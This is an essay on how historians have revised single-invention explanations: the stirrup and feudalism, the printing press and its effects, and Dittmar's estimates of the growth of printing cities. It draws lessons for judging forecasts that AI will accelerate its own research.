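# Single-invention explanations of history: why they are revised, and what AI takeoff stories take from them

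## What single-invention explanations and AI takeoff stories claim

A single-invention explanation attributes a large social or economic change mainly to one device or technique. Three have become standard examples, and historians have argued over each for decades.

In one single-invention explanation, the stirrup produced feudalism, the medieval order in which a lord gave a follower land in return for military service and an oath of loyalty. The American historian Lynn White argued in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962) that stirrups let a rider strike much harder with a lance, so armies came to depend on horsemen, who needed land to keep their horses.

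The printing press is credited with two great changes, the Reformation and modern science. Printers could quickly make many nearly identical copies of a text, so religious dissent reached more readers than the Church could silence, and scholars in distant towns could check and correct the same tables and diagrams. *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (Eisenstein, 1979) was the first full-scale treatment of the subject.

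Single-invention explanations of the Industrial Revolution, Britain's change from hand production to machinery and factories, usually credit the steam engine. James Watt patented an improved engine in 1769, and in the traditional account cheap power from coal then drove the mills, the mines and later the railways. In 1948 the economic historian T. S. Ashton called the engine "the pivot on which industry swung into the modern age".

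Some forecasters of artificial intelligence make a similar claim about the future. In the simplest version, AI becomes good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement, and rapid change in the rest of the world follows. This is usually called takeoff, meaning the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or in which its effects on the world accelerate sharply. People at AI companies devise training methods, test them and decide what to try next. The forecasters reason that once AI systems can do that work, a company can run thousands of copies of them day and night. The copies produce a better system, which does better research, and each round takes less time than the one before. After enough rounds, AI outperforms people in most fields, and science, industry and war change quickly as a result. The story combines two claims, that AI will speed up its own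 improvement inside the laboratories and that the effects will spread to everyone else, and a reader can accept one and doubt the other.

A forecaster makes the same kind of causal claim as a historian explaining the Reformation, so the same distinctions apply. The forecaster's task is harder because historians already know that the Reformation happened, while a forecaster starts with the cause and must also argue that the event will happen.

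### Possible, necessary, sufficient

Karl Marx put the historical version boldly when he wrote that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) examined that line, asking what "gives" could mean and whether industrial technology is the necessary and sufficient condition for capitalism. Writers on technology often don't distinguish between saying that a technology makes a kind of society possible, that it is necessary for that society, and that it is sufficient to produce it.

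Whether an invention is necessary for an outcome depends on the available substitutes, and whether it is sufficient depends on what else is already in place. Suppose a family eats strawberries in January because it owns a freezer. The freezer isn't necessary if a nearby shop sells imported fruit, but it would be in a village where no shop sold fruit in winter. Nor is it sufficient, since somebody had to pick the berries in June and freeze them. But if the family already had a full strawberry patch, a power supply and a habit of storing food, buying a freezer might have been enough.

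The berries, the electricity and the work in June are complementary inputs, things an invention needs alongside it to have its effect. For a machine, they may be skills, capital, other inventions, laws or a way of organising work. Heilbroner lists many for the steam engine. Its makers needed some knowledge of how steam expands and the ability to cast large iron cylinders accurately. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton had great trouble getting a piston to fit its cylinder. Turning the engine into an industrial technology also required a machine-tool trade, other industries able to alter their products to suit the new technology, and enough capital to support so much specialisation. The factory then needed workers who would work in one place on the machine's schedule.

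White's stirrup argument shows how much the strength of a claim can vary within one book. As Hemming sets it out in *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, White argued that in the 730s the Frankish ruler Charles Martel saw what a rider braced by stirrups could do with a lance. The Frankish army then shifted from infantry to cavalry and took up a new spear, and the mounted warriors received land on which to raise warhorses. Over the next two generations Martel's successors, the Carolingians, carried both the stirrup and feudalism across much of Europe. White wrote that the stirrup "made possible" the medieval man on horseback. In the same paragraph he made the stronger claim that its influence on history was "catalytic", though a catalyst still needs the other ingredients. Elsewhere in the book he held that a new device "merely opens a door, it does not compel one to enter". A critic can refute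 the strongest of these statements and leave the weakest standing, and a defender can retreat from one to another without noticing. White later remarked in *Cultural Climates and Technological Advance in the Middle Ages* that historical explanation is seldom "a matter of one billiard ball striking another".

Eisenstein was more guarded from the start. In her preface she points out that her title calls printing *an* agent of change, and she rejects explanations that rest on a single variable. She wanted to explain why "many variables, long present, began to interact in new ways", with printing as the late addition. She also used "printing press" as shorthand for a cluster of changes that included movable metal type and oil-based ink, and she started from the spread of print shops through many towns over about two decades rather than from one device in one workshop in Mainz. Many readers know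 a thesis only from summaries like the publisher's at the front of her abridged edition, *The Printing Revolution in Early Modern Europe*, which makes the stronger claim that printing "effected" the Renaissance, the Reformation and the rise of modern science.

These cases reflect technological determinism, the general view that technology drives social change in a direction that people and institutions do little to alter. *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith 1994), a collection of thirteen essays, examines how far and by what means a society's technology determines its political, social, economic and cultural forms. Historians often use "determinism" as a criticism. Hemming notes that the word tends to imply oversimplification and too much reliance on one category of evidence.

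Heilbroner thought a qualified version could survive the reproach. He argued first that technology develops in a rough order, so that no society reaches the hydroelectric plant before it has mastered the steam-mill. As evidence, he noted that several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology does not make great leaps (nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500), and that technical progress gives the impression of being predictable in principle. He admitted that some past forecasts had been ludicrous, but he thought many scientists would be willing to say in general terms what technology could do twenty-five or even fifty years ahead. He conceded that none of this amounted to proof. He then argued that a given technology demands a certain kind of workforce and supervision. He corrected Marx on this point, because the Soviet Union had much the same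 machinery as older capitalist countries but no capitalists, so the steam-mill gives you at most "society with the industrial manager". Heilbroner also thought society influenced technology, since ambitious inventor-manufacturers had created the steam-mill in a market economy that rewarded them. He called the resulting position "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher William James.

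White gave a different argument for granting technology some independence. The water mill appeared almost simultaneously in Jutland, northern Anatolia and China in the first century BC. Cannon appeared in Florence in 1326, in England in 1327 and in China in 1332. It is hard to believe that such different societies had the same social need in the same few years, and White concluded that technology has a certain autonomy in its development. This argument concerns where inventions come from, but determinism also has to show how they affect societies. If Jutland and Han China both had water mills and remained as different as before, the mill did not produce the same kind of society in both places.

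### Five questions

Arguments this general rarely settle anything about a particular invention. Five narrower questions are more useful. No single kind of evidence answers all five, and much of the disagreement about stirrups, presses and engines comes from people who answer one and think they have answered them all.

*When was the invention in wide use?* The date of invention is often the wrong date, because a cause has to be at work on a sufficient scale before its supposed effect. Heilbroner points out that Hero of Alexandria built a steam device in antiquity, but it remained an expensive toy. Historians look for evidence of wide use in dated documents, excavated objects, pictures and counts of machines. A social change that comes before wide use is a much more serious difficulty for an explanation than a long delay afterward. A delay is less damaging when the invention is a general-purpose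 technology, one that has many uses, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The economic historian Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, notes that economists who study such technologies expect a minimal effect on productivity at first and the largest effects decades later. Their usual examples are steam, electricity and computing. Even the right order does not establish a cause, and Heilbroner warned that arguments about technical sequences easily slide from "after this" to "because of this". With AI, the date to look for is when AI systems do most of the research in a laboratory, which may come well after the first impressive demonstration.

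The most direct test of whether an invention was necessary or sufficient for a change is to compare what happened in different places. Heilbroner quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan on engineers who credited the typewriter with bringing women into offices. Japan had women office workers but made almost no use of typewriters, so the machine cannot have been necessary. White's history of the windmill tests sufficiency. The first working windmills appeared in the tenth century in eastern Iran and Afghanistan, in dry, windy country with few streams to turn a water mill, and White found no evidence that they spread to the rest of the Islamic world. In Europe the windmill appeared in Yorkshire in 1185, in a different form, and spread quickly. German crusaders took it to Syria within seven years, yet in 1206 the engineer al-Jazari, writing at Edessa, dismissed the idea of driving a mill by wind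 as nonsense. White attributed the contrast to how much each culture valued invention, though he also called the state of scholarship on Islamic technology deplorable. All such comparisons are weak because places differ in many ways at once, and the ones that take up a device may be the ones that were already changing. Takeoff forecasts are hard to test this way, because a change that starts in one laboratory and soon reaches every country leaves few places to compare.

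*How large was its effect?* An invention may be early, widespread and useful and still account for little of the change it is said to explain. Measuring its effect requires a quantity, such as the force of a blow from horseback, the price of a book or the cost of a year's power from an engine. Economists estimate effects on a whole country with growth accounting, which divides economic growth into the shares due to labour, capital and better technique. A large improvement in one trade has little effect on a national economy if few people work in that trade. Similarly, AI that greatly speeds up one part of research has a limited effect on research as a whole if the other parts stay as slow as they were.

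An invention can depend on other conditions to succeed. Heilbroner's best example is the system of interchangeable parts, which lets a workshop assemble a product from identical pieces without fitting each by hand. France developed the system first and England did so independently, but it took root in neither country, for lack of government interest or a market. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. An invention that needed many other conditions may still have been important, since it may have been the last thing missing. Forecasters can use these conditions as a list of what to check. For automated AI research, the list includes compute, the hardware and running time available for training AI, running it and testing ideas.

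*What would have happened without it?* Historians call the imagined alternative a counterfactual, and it is the hardest of the five to establish because nobody can observe it. Crafts points out that growth accounting can give the share of growth that came through a technology, but not how much faster growth was because of it. Without steam engines, investors would have put their money into something else, which makes the measured share too high as an answer to the counterfactual question. The engines may also have drawn in investment that would not otherwise have come, which would make the share too low. Crafts thought that only a complex modelling exercise could estimate the two effects.

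Much also depends on what one imagines away. Removing James Watt alone might have caused a delay, if simultaneous discovery is as common as Heilbroner believed. Removing one engine design would have left others, as it would in aviation, where Gilfillan counted 21 basically different means of flying. Removing everything Eisenstein includes in "printing press" would have left Europe with scribes. Forecasters must also choose what to imagine away. The test of a takeoff story is a comparison with a world in which people continue AI research by themselves and AI improves at the pace they can manage. The story holds only if the gap between that world and the predicted one is large.

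## Documents, excavated objects and reconstructions: the stirrup and the printed book

White's explanation of feudalism has five steps, each dependent on the one before: stirrups, the lance charge, Charles Martel's heavy cavalry, grants of land, and feudalism. Because stirrups support a rider from the sides, a horseman could clamp a lance under one arm and strike with the weight of the galloping horse behind it. Historians call a lance held this way a couched lance, and this way of fighting mounted shock combat. Warhorses, spare mounts and armour were expensive, so Martel, whose Franks ruled most of what is now France and western Germany, took land from the Church and granted it to men who would serve on horseback.

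Much of this was already old in 1962. The legal historian Heinrich Brunner proposed in 1887 that feudalism was a side-effect of the Franks' turn to mounted shock combat, according to Gans's (2002) summary of the dispute. Brunner thought the Franks made this change because of war with Muslim armies from Spain, above all the battle of Poitiers in 732. White kept the reform and the land grants but rejected this cause, because he doubted that the invasions were dangerous enough to make a ruler reorganise a whole society and offend the Church. *The Stirrup Controversy* (Sloan 1994), a post to a discussion list for medievalists, quotes White's conclusion that Brunner's structure stands "save its keystone" and that the answer to the puzzle lies "not in the documents but in archaeology".

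White argued by elimination. He had a sudden military reform with no visible motive and a new object that seemed to appear at the right time, so he concluded that the object had prompted the reform. *Student Book Review* (2016), a student's review published by MIT OpenCourseWare, describes the stirrup as the only logical solution White had left. White had a good reason to look beyond documents. Only a small literate minority wrote those of the eighth century, and he thought that excavated objects, pictures and the histories of words could answer questions those writers never raised. But reasoning by elimination fails if someone finds an explanation it left out, and it fails more badly if the event it explains did not happen.

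### The breaks in the chain

Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton replied to White in 1963 in the journal *Past & Present*, under the title "Technical Determinism". Hilton addressed White's separate thesis about the heavy plough, and Sawyer addressed the stirrup. Sawyer argued that a stirrup may make a new way of fighting possible without explaining why anyone adopted it. He also thought White had dated the finds more firmly than the evidence allowed.

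White had partly conceded the objection about inference in advance when he remarked that a device opens a door but nobody has to enter it. Alex Roland reviewed the dispute in 2003 and concluded that the critics had often passed over such qualifications. He also pointed out that the stirrup chapter began as a public lecture, a form that encourages overstatement, as Hemming notes in *Sources & Suggestions for Further Research*. The charge of determinism therefore did White limited harm, but the complaint about evidence did more once other historians followed it up.

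In 1970 Donald Bullough and Bernard Bachrach re-examined the written sources and asked whether there had been a cavalry reform at all. Bachrach went through White's points one at a time. He found that Martel's campaigns involved many sieges, where a lance charge is useless, and he found no good evidence that heavy cavalry had become the centre of the army. A Latin chronicle written in Muslim-ruled Spain some twenty years after Poitiers describes the northerners standing as still as a wall, which suggests they fought on foot. According to Hemming, Bachrach's article more or less ended the debate. Kelly DeVries, surveying the controversy in 1992, found that neither White nor anyone else had answered Bullough and Bachrach.

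Their criticism was the most damaging because White's reasoning started from the reform. Without a sudden reform in the 730s, the stirrup had nothing to explain, and the steps from cavalry to land and from land to feudalism had no basis. But few narrative sources survive from Martel's reign, and mostly clergy wrote them, with little interest in how soldiers rode. Historians can be fairly confident that nobody recorded a revolution in cavalry, but they are less sure that cavalry didn't change.

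Archaeologists, meanwhile, moved the stirrup's arrival in the West to an earlier date. White thought it came through the Islamic world after 700. Most specialists now credit the Avars, a steppe people who settled in what is now Hungary in the later sixth century and buried hundreds of stirrups with their dead. The *Strategikon*, a Byzantine military manual from about the same time, also mentions stirrups. It advises medical orderlies to hang both on the left side of the saddle so that a wounded soldier can climb up behind them.

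Very little physical evidence of stirrups survives from the Byzantine army. Penn, Russell and Wilson (2021), in *On the Roman-Byzantine adoption of the stirrup once more*, count at most seven previously known examples from the sixth and seventh centuries, some of them doubtful. They add an iron stirrup that excavators found in 1990 on the floor of an ornamental pool at Aphrodisias, a city in western Turkey. Nobody could date it closely until new excavations between 2012 and 2017 cleared the whole pool. The bottom layer of debris contained coins from 643 or 644, so workers must have dumped the debris there no earlier than that, but the stirrup could already have been old when it went in. Penn and colleagues date it to the first half of the seventh century, and almost certainly before 660.

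Archaeologists have also argued over what counts as a stirrup. Florin Curta classed two similar D-shaped objects from Serbia as mounting aids because he thought them too flimsy to ride with. Penn and colleagues answer that a mounting aid must briefly carry the rider's whole weight, so it ought to be at least as strong as a stirrup. If they are right, the number of known early stirrups rises, and the Avars may not have been the only people to pass the device on.

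None of this dates wide use among the Franks. For that, Hemming's *Spread* uses the French historian Philippe Contamine's count of burials from the eastern Frankish lands. Of roughly 700 excavated graves that seem to hold warriors, 135 contain equipment for a horseman, and 13 contain stirrups. That is about one cavalryman in ten around the end of the seventh century. The figure is a poor guide to Martel's time because the Franks were giving up burying goods with the dead just as his family came to power. A shortage of stirrups in eighth-century graves may therefore reflect the change in burial custom.

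The military historian Matthew Bennett wrote in 1995 that, on the pictorial evidence, westerners did not use the stirrup until at least the middle of the ninth century. Artists often copied older models, so pictures may lag behind practice. Even so, neither kind of evidence supports White's date of the 730s. The Avar and Byzantine finds put stirrups in Europe more than a century earlier, and the pictures put their general use in the West a century or more later.

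Contamine drew the same conclusion from later evidence. The Anglo-Saxons knew of stirrups but did not use them against the Normans at Hastings in 1066. The Bayeux Tapestry, made around 1080, shows stirrups, but its Norman horsemen throw their lances and stab overhand as well as couching them. Contamine preferred "a version of the facts which stresses the slowness of the evolution". White could still be partly right, since slow change can be large, but this version rules out a ruler who saw the point of stirrups in the 730s and remade a society within two generations.

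Sloan disputes the chain with evidence from outside France. Heavily armoured cavalry fought effectively without stirrups long before 700, in Persia and the late Roman Empire among other places. After 700, the Byzantines and others had armoured horsemen with stirrups but did not become feudal. So stirrups were neither necessary for heavy cavalry nor sufficient for feudalism. Sloan also suggests that the causation could run the other way, with the warrior class coming first and the cavalry following. The German military historian Hans Delbrück had argued around 1900 that disciplined infantry needs a society that trains people to fight as a body. The Franks prized individual warriors, so a Frankish leader with a small band of strong men would give them the best equipment for fighting alone, a horse and armour.

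### Riding without stirrups

White's second step, that stirrups made the lance charge possible, is a physical claim that people can test today. The standard view had been that Roman cavalry lacked both stirrups and a proper saddle, so a rider could not have struck hard without falling off.

In 1984 the illustrator and experimental archaeologist Peter Connolly was preparing a small book about a Roman cavalryman and decided to build a Roman saddle and ride it. Connolly's *The Roman Saddle* describes how he worked from pieces of leather from the Netherlands and bronze plates, called stiffeners, that fitted the horns at the corners of the seat. No complete saddle survives, and nobody has ever found the leather and the bronze together (Connolly and Van Driel-Murray, 1991). Connolly chose a pony of fourteen hands, the average height of the horses from a Roman cavalry fort at Krefeld in Germany,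 and shaped a frame of laminated wood to its back. He took the dimensions of the rear from a pair of stiffeners from Rottweil. For the sides he had to guess how the leather had been stitched, and he tore one cover and wore out the edges of another before the leather fitted the wood.

Connolly's reconstruction met considerable opposition at a conference in 1985, and the stitching was its weakest point. Then the leather specialist Carol van Driel-Murray examined two scraps of a saddle from Castleford in Yorkshire and found that the stitch holes matched along the seam Connolly had proposed. This is stronger support than a comfortable ride, because Connolly had not used the Castleford pieces in his design.

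The saddle has four horns, two behind the hips and two that curve over the thighs. A rider who slides back lodges between the rear horns, and a rider who starts to fall can tighten the knees under the front ones. Connolly found the seat so secure that he had difficulty getting off. He then ran more thorough trials at Durham in 1986, with the saddle bolted to a wooden horse. The archaeologist David Breeze vaulted into it about a dozen times without stirrups, and a re-enactor also managed it in a 12-kilogram armoured shirt. A rider with a 7-kilogram shield and a copy of a Roman cavalry sword could lean out until the sword's point reached almost two metres to the side, then pull back upright with the left thigh against a horn. Connolly concluded that the horns did almost the same job as stirrups, and that historians would have to reconsider the view that shock tactics were impossible without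 stirrups.

That is a large conclusion to draw from slashing with a sword, probably on a stationary horse. Ann Hyland, a historian and professional horse trainer, took the test further by riding live horses with Connolly's equipment. Hemming writes that Connolly and Hyland "conclusively demonstrated" that mounted combat with a heavy lance does not require stirrups. Marcus Junkelmann's review *Ann Hyland, Equus* is more reserved about her 1990 book. Junkelmann, who had often ridden in reconstructed Roman gear himself, agreed that the seat was secure and that Roman cavalry could carry out serious shock attacks. But he noted that Hyland had evidently not practised with weapons in her right hand or fully equipped herself and the horse, and that she had adopted Connolly's reconstructions without weighing the alternatives. Hyland's later book, *The Medieval Warhorse* (1994), does report the use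 of a thrusting spear.

Other riders have been less comfortable with weapons. *Alternative Reconstruction of a First Century AD Roman Cavalry Saddle* reports a survey of 40 Roman re-enactors who used saddles of Connolly's type. They felt stable at every pace, apart from some less experienced riders who had trouble at the trot, but with sword, lance or bow they lacked confidence in the saddle and leaned out less. The researcher suspected the wooden frame, for which there is hardly any archaeological evidence, and built a version from straw and fleece, meant to let the rider's legs wrap around the horse. In a trial on a mechanical horse, its panels followed the shape of the back better than those of Connolly's saddle, but its horns bent too easily without bronze stiffeners. Connolly's saddle is thus one possible Roman saddle, and the choice of materials affects how well a rider can fight from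 a saddle.

*An experimental investigation of late medieval combat with the couched lance* (Williams, Edge and Capwell, 2016) is the most direct test of White's claim. It measured the energy riders delivered when they struck a target with a lance under different conditions. Riders holding the lance only by the arm delivered between 90 and 200 joules, and even a rider with no saddle could deliver 100. Stirrups made little difference, if any. Riders gained more from the arrêt, a stop that let the breastplate take part of the recoil. With it, they regularly passed 200 joules and sometimes reached 250. Armourers introduced the arrêt in the fourteenth century, some six hundred years after Martel.

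Reconstructions are very good at refuting claims that something could not be done, because one success is enough. Together these experiments refute the idea that a horseman without stirrups could not strike a heavy blow and stay mounted. They are much weaker evidence about the eighth century, and they cannot show how many of Martel's men had stirrups or why he gave away land. Connolly's saddle is a first-century Roman design, and a Frankish rider may have sat on something less secure. The test riders were also mostly experts or enthusiasts, while the stirrup may have mattered most to people with less skill. Penn and colleagues think the Byzantine army probably adopted it partly because it needed to train troops quickly for demanding kinds of mounted combat. Sloan cites a historian of early Islamic armies who found that Arab riders despised leather-loop stirrups as a sign of weakness, until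 a governor in Khurasan, in the east of the caliphate, forced his troops to use iron ones. Good riders saw no need for stirrups, but the governor was responsible for all his riders. The military historian Philip Rance's judgement that stirrups "probably made easier what was already possible" fits both the experiments and the stirrup's slow spread.

### What the stirrup was supposed to explain

The last link of the chain has been revised for a different reason, as many historians came to doubt that feudalism was a single thing. Elizabeth Brown argued in 1974 that the word covers such varied arrangements that historians would do better without it. In *Fiefs and Vassals* (1994), Susan Reynolds traced the textbook picture of lords granting fiefs to vassals largely to much later lawyers and scholars. If lords and followers made many kinds of bargain, in different regions and at different dates,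 there was no single eighth-century event for the stirrup to cause.

There is still the narrower question of why mounted warriors with land came to dominate so much of Europe. Several of the military historians Sloan cites point to the Viking and Magyar raids of the ninth and tenth centuries, when a local lord with a few horsemen could respond faster than a distant king could raise an army. On this account, the cause was a need for defence that arose a century or more after Martel. This also explains, as White's version does not, why power ended up in local hands even though the Carolingian rulers had been fighting wars of conquest far from home.

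Teaching materials still use White's sequence. The 2021 edition of *Medieval Europe: A Short History*, an undergraduate textbook by Judith Bennett and Sandy Bardsley, says that the stirrup led to a reliance on cavalry and a new class of full-time fighters, and that vassalage then met their need for support. Hemming, who quotes the passage, notes that Bennett and Bardsley had just explained the problems with the word "feudalism", but kept White's sequence and used "vassalage" instead. The University of Oxford's *Stirrups*, a teaching page from 2018, gives a milder version. It credits stirrups, saddles, spurs and horseshoes together with making the mounted knight's dominance possible, then describes the spread of feudal hierarchies as a way to maintain such armies. Adding three more inventions makes the account less dependent on the stirrup, but it still relies on the step from cavalry to land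 grants, for which Bullough and Bachrach found no evidence.

### Print shops and the records of a trade

In *Horse-Collar Capitalism*, his 1962 Spectator review of White's book, the historian John Hale described the book as part of a revival of explanations by invention. He remarked that historians no longer believed the printing press had dragged medieval people into the modern world. Seventeen years later, Eisenstein argued that they had underrated the press. Printers often put their name, their town and the date in their books, and they left contracts, accounts and lawsuits, so historians can establish when printing came into wide use without the finds from graves and pools that they rely on for the stirrup. They have argued instead about what printing changed.

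Eisenstein (1979) named three effects of printing, which she called dissemination, standardisation and fixity. Dissemination is the plainest, since more copies reached more people at a lower price. For example, in 1483 the Ripoli press in Florence charged three florins per gathering of pages to set and print a Latin translation of Plato's dialogues. A scribe might have charged one florin per gathering for a single copy, but the press produced 1,025, so the labour for each copy cost about 340 times less. With more copies available, one person could also own books that earlier scholars had to travel to see, and could notice contradictions between them. Eisenstein's best case is the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe. As a teenager in the 1560s, Tycho could compare printed tables based on Ptolemy's astronomy with printed tables based on Copernicus's, check both against the sky and find both wrong.

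Standardisation means that readers in different places had the same text. Eisenstein claimed that early printed copies were alike enough for scholars in distant towns to write to each other about the same passage on the same page, not that they were identical. Her evidence included errata, the lists of corrections that printers added to their books, because a printer can tell every reader to correct a given line only if that line is in the same place in every copy.

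Eisenstein used "fixity" to mean that printing kept a text from changing as it was copied. Each scribe who copies a manuscript adds mistakes, so a much-copied work tends to get worse, and a text with few copies can disappear. A printed edition survives because it has many copies, and a later edition can start from it and improve on it. The mapmaker Abraham Ortelius, whose atlas first appeared in 1570, asked readers for corrections and put them into later editions. Eisenstein thought much of modern science depended on this sort of accumulation.

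Adrian Johns (1998), in *The Nature of the Book*, argued that printing did not inherently have these qualities. Johns studied mainly seventeenth-century London, using the records of the Stationers' Company, the guild that ran the English book trade from its royal charter in 1557. Its members registered the titles they meant to publish, which gave them a recognised claim to the work. Its officers could search printing houses and seize illicit books, and its court settled disputes over who had copied from whom. In these records Johns found a trade full of piracy, false imprints and disputed texts. A buyer could not tell from the printed page whether the author had approved it, or whether the name and date on the front were true. Elsewhere in Europe, a pirated edition of Luther's German Bible translation appeared before the authorised one. No two surviving copies of the first collected edition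 of Shakespeare, from 1623, are quite the same, because the printers kept correcting pages during the print run.

Johns argues that readers came to trust printed books because people made them trustworthy, through guild rules, licences, the reputations of particular booksellers and the habits of particular groups of readers. The Royal Society of London, founded in 1660, kept its own register of discoveries, chose its own printers and licensed books itself, because its members did not think that print alone would protect their claims. Johns sees Tycho's career in the same way. Tycho built a press and a paper mill on his own island and gave many of his books to princes and scholars. He would have had less reason to do this if printing had guaranteed that accurate texts reached the right readers. For Johns, a text is fixed only to the extent that people recognise it as fixed and treat it that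 way.

Johns's last major example is a dispute over a star catalogue. In 1712 Isaac Newton and Edmond Halley published the observations of John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, against his wishes and in a form he thought corrupt. Flamsteed eventually obtained about 300 of the 400 copies and burned them. The episode supports Johns's view that printing a text did not make it authoritative, even to its own author. It also partly supports Eisenstein, because about a hundred copies stayed out of Flamsteed's reach, whereas he could have burned a single manuscript and left nothing.

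The *American Historical Review* printed an exchange between Eisenstein and Johns in 2002. Eisenstein objected that Johns had not dealt with her subject, the change from hand-copying to print in the fifteenth century, because his study of London two centuries later has no scribes to compare with the printers. She argued that careless copyists might have given readers more to complain about than careless printers did. She also rejected the suggestion that she had left people out, since she had written at length about master printers and their workshops. Johns answered that she was asking what printing did to European culture, while he was asking how printing came to have the character that she took as her starting point.

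Johns was right that the press did not make texts reliable by itself. The Stationers' records show people working for generations to make printed texts reliable, and the searches and the register would have been unnecessary if the machine had guaranteed reliability. The guild and the licence were complementary inputs, in the sense of Heilbroner's steam engine example. But Johns's evidence does not support the stronger conclusion, drawn by some readers, that the press itself made little difference. A register of titles is worth keeping only if someone can produce a thousand copies of one. The stronger conclusion would also require evidence that the same guild rules could have made manuscripts as uniform and plentiful as printed books, and the Ripoli figures suggest that they could not.

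Eisenstein's position is strongest on the cost and number of books, and on the ability of distant readers to refer to the same page. It is weaker on the Reformation and on science. As she acknowledged, she worked more from other historians' studies than from archives, and she chose examples in which print plainly helped someone, such as Tycho. Such cases show how printing could have contributed to a large change, but not how large the contribution was or how often a town acquired a press and changed little. Trade records from one city cannot show this either. Answering these questions requires comparing places that had presses with places that did not, or Europe with China, where printers had been at work for centuries before Gutenberg.

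## Comparisons between places: printing cities, heavy ploughs and the contraceptive pill

At the widest scale, historians can compare the effects of printing across whole societies. Bi Sheng, a Chinese artisan, made movable type from baked clay in the 1040s, and Korean printers were casting metal type long before Gutenberg. The oldest surviving book printed with metal type is Korean and dates from 1377. Neither country afterwards had anything like the Reformation, so movable type cannot have been enough to cause one.

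It is much harder to say what else was missing in China. Chinese readers use thousands of characters, so a printer needed a huge stock of type. Most printers went on carving each page into a wooden block, which they could store and reuse whenever buyers appeared. China therefore had plenty of printed books without movable type, which made less difference there than in Europe, where the alternative was copying by hand. China and Europe also differed in religion, government and trade, and a historian could argue that any of these differences was the one that mattered.

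The Ottoman Empire is a closer test, because printers there used Gutenberg's own technique. Jewish printers had a Hebrew press in Istanbul by 1493, and Armenians and Greeks later set up presses for their own communities. But the sultan did not authorise a press for Ottoman Turkish, which used Arabic script, until 1727. In 2012 the economists Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin attributed the delay to how rulers secured obedience. A ruler whose subjects think him legitimate can collect taxes cheaply, and Ottoman sultans relied on religious scholars to vouch for them. Those scholars owed part of their standing to controlling how texts were copied and taught. Cheap books would have weakened the scholars and so made the empire more expensive to rule. Guns posed no such threat, and the Ottomans adopted them quickly. European rulers depended less on the Church's endorsement by 1450, so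 they had little reason to protect it from the press. On this account, the sultan could allow printing in the eighteenth century because he had found other supporters, though his permit still excluded religious books.

Many accounts of the delay also say that Sultan Bayezid II forbade printing in Arabic script in 1485 and that Selim I renewed the order in 1515. In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), the historian Kathryn Schwartz found no text of either decree. She traced the story to European writers, among them the French traveller André Thevet in 1584, and to later authors who repeated it. Explanations based on institutions therefore need the same checks as explanations based on inventions, such as White's stirrup argument, which ran into trouble when historians looked for the Frankish cavalry reform and could not find it. Coşgel and his co-authors can still argue that sultans had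 little reason to encourage printing. But if nobody banned it, perhaps few readers of Arabic script wanted printed books enough to pay for them, and a theory of why a ruler would obstruct the press does not explain low demand.

### Cities with and without presses

Economists have tried to reduce the number of differences by comparing smaller places that resemble each other more closely. In a method called difference-in-differences, they compare how much places that got an invention changed with how much places without it changed over the same period. If a town with a press grew from 10,000 people to 15,000 while a similar town without one grew from 10,000 to 13,000, they would attribute the extra 2,000 to the press. The method removes lasting differences, such as one town always having been richer, and anything that affected both towns equally, such as a run of good harvests. It works only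 if the two towns would have grown by the same amount without the press, which nobody can observe. The best available check is whether they were growing at the same rate beforehand.

Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, applied the method to European cities. He used catalogues of early books, which record where printers worked, to identify 205 cities that had a press by 1500. Almost no city has usable income figures for the period, so he used population as a substitute. Because deaths outnumbered births in these cities, they grew mainly by attracting migrants, who usually went where trade was good.

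The cities that got presses had grown no faster than others between 1400 and 1500, but they pulled ahead in the following century. Dittmar measured their lead in log points. A lead of 0.19 log points means that a city ended the century about 21% larger than a similar city that began it at the same size. The size of the lead depends on the method.

| Method | Lead of printing cities, 1500–1600 (log points) | Difference in size by 1600 |
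|---|---|---|
| Comparing cities with allowance for size, location and institutions | 0.19 | 21% |
| Following the same 202 cities from 1300 to 1800 | 0.34 | 40% |
| Using distance from Mainz as an instrument | 0.58 | 79% |

The abstract gives a figure that matches none of these, that printing cities grew 60% faster than otherwise similar ones. It may be left over from an earlier version. In a column for the economics site VoxEU, written before the article appeared, Dittmar reported gains of 21, 35 and 60 percentage points by different methods, when average city growth was 30%. Growing 60% faster is a much smaller effect than gaining 60 percentage points. If a typical city grew by 30%, from 10,000 to 13,000, the first would take a printing city of the same starting size to 14,800 and the second to 19,000. The article's conclusion summarizes the results better, giving a gain of 20 to 78 percentage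 points.

### Distance from Mainz as an instrument

The largest estimate comes from Dittmar's response to the objection that printers may have chosen cities that were about to grow anyway. Economists deal with this problem by looking for an instrument, something that affects whether a place gets the invention but has no other connection with the outcome. If growth varies with the instrument, the invention must be the reason.

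Dittmar used distance from Mainz as an instrument for whether a city got a press early. Casting good type took a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and the early printers treated the recipe as a trade secret. The first known published description of the process dates from 1540, and until then the technique mostly moved with the people who knew it. Nearly all the printers who set up presses across Europe before 1500 were Germans, and most had trained with Gutenberg and his partners or with their former apprentices. They looked for a city with steady demand and a backer with money, and had little reason to move on once they found one. A city near Mainz was therefore more likely to get a press early, whatever its prospects.

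Among 410 cities, a city about 2.7 times as far from Mainz as another was six percentage points less likely to have a press by 1500, and it grew by about 0.03 log points less over the next century. If distance affected growth only through presses, having a press raised growth by 0.03 divided by 0.06, or about half a log point. The unrounded figures give 0.58.

This estimate is uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from almost no effect to a city three times as large. It is also hard to confirm that distance had no other connection with growth. Dittmar reports no significant relationship between the two in 1400–1500, before the press could have mattered. But the estimate for that century is −0.05, larger in magnitude than the −0.03 for the century after, and it is insignificant only because it is imprecise. Cities near Mainz may already have been growing somewhat faster. In Dittmar's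 favour, an earlier version that compared cities only within the same country found that more distant cities grew faster in 1400–1500, though that result was also insignificant.

Dittmar also repeated the exercise with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and found no significant results. This is weaker support than it seems. The estimates range from −14.25 for Paris to 2.21 for Wittenberg, which suggests that distance from most of these cities was a poor predictor of which cities got a press, so a test using those distances would be unlikely to find anything.

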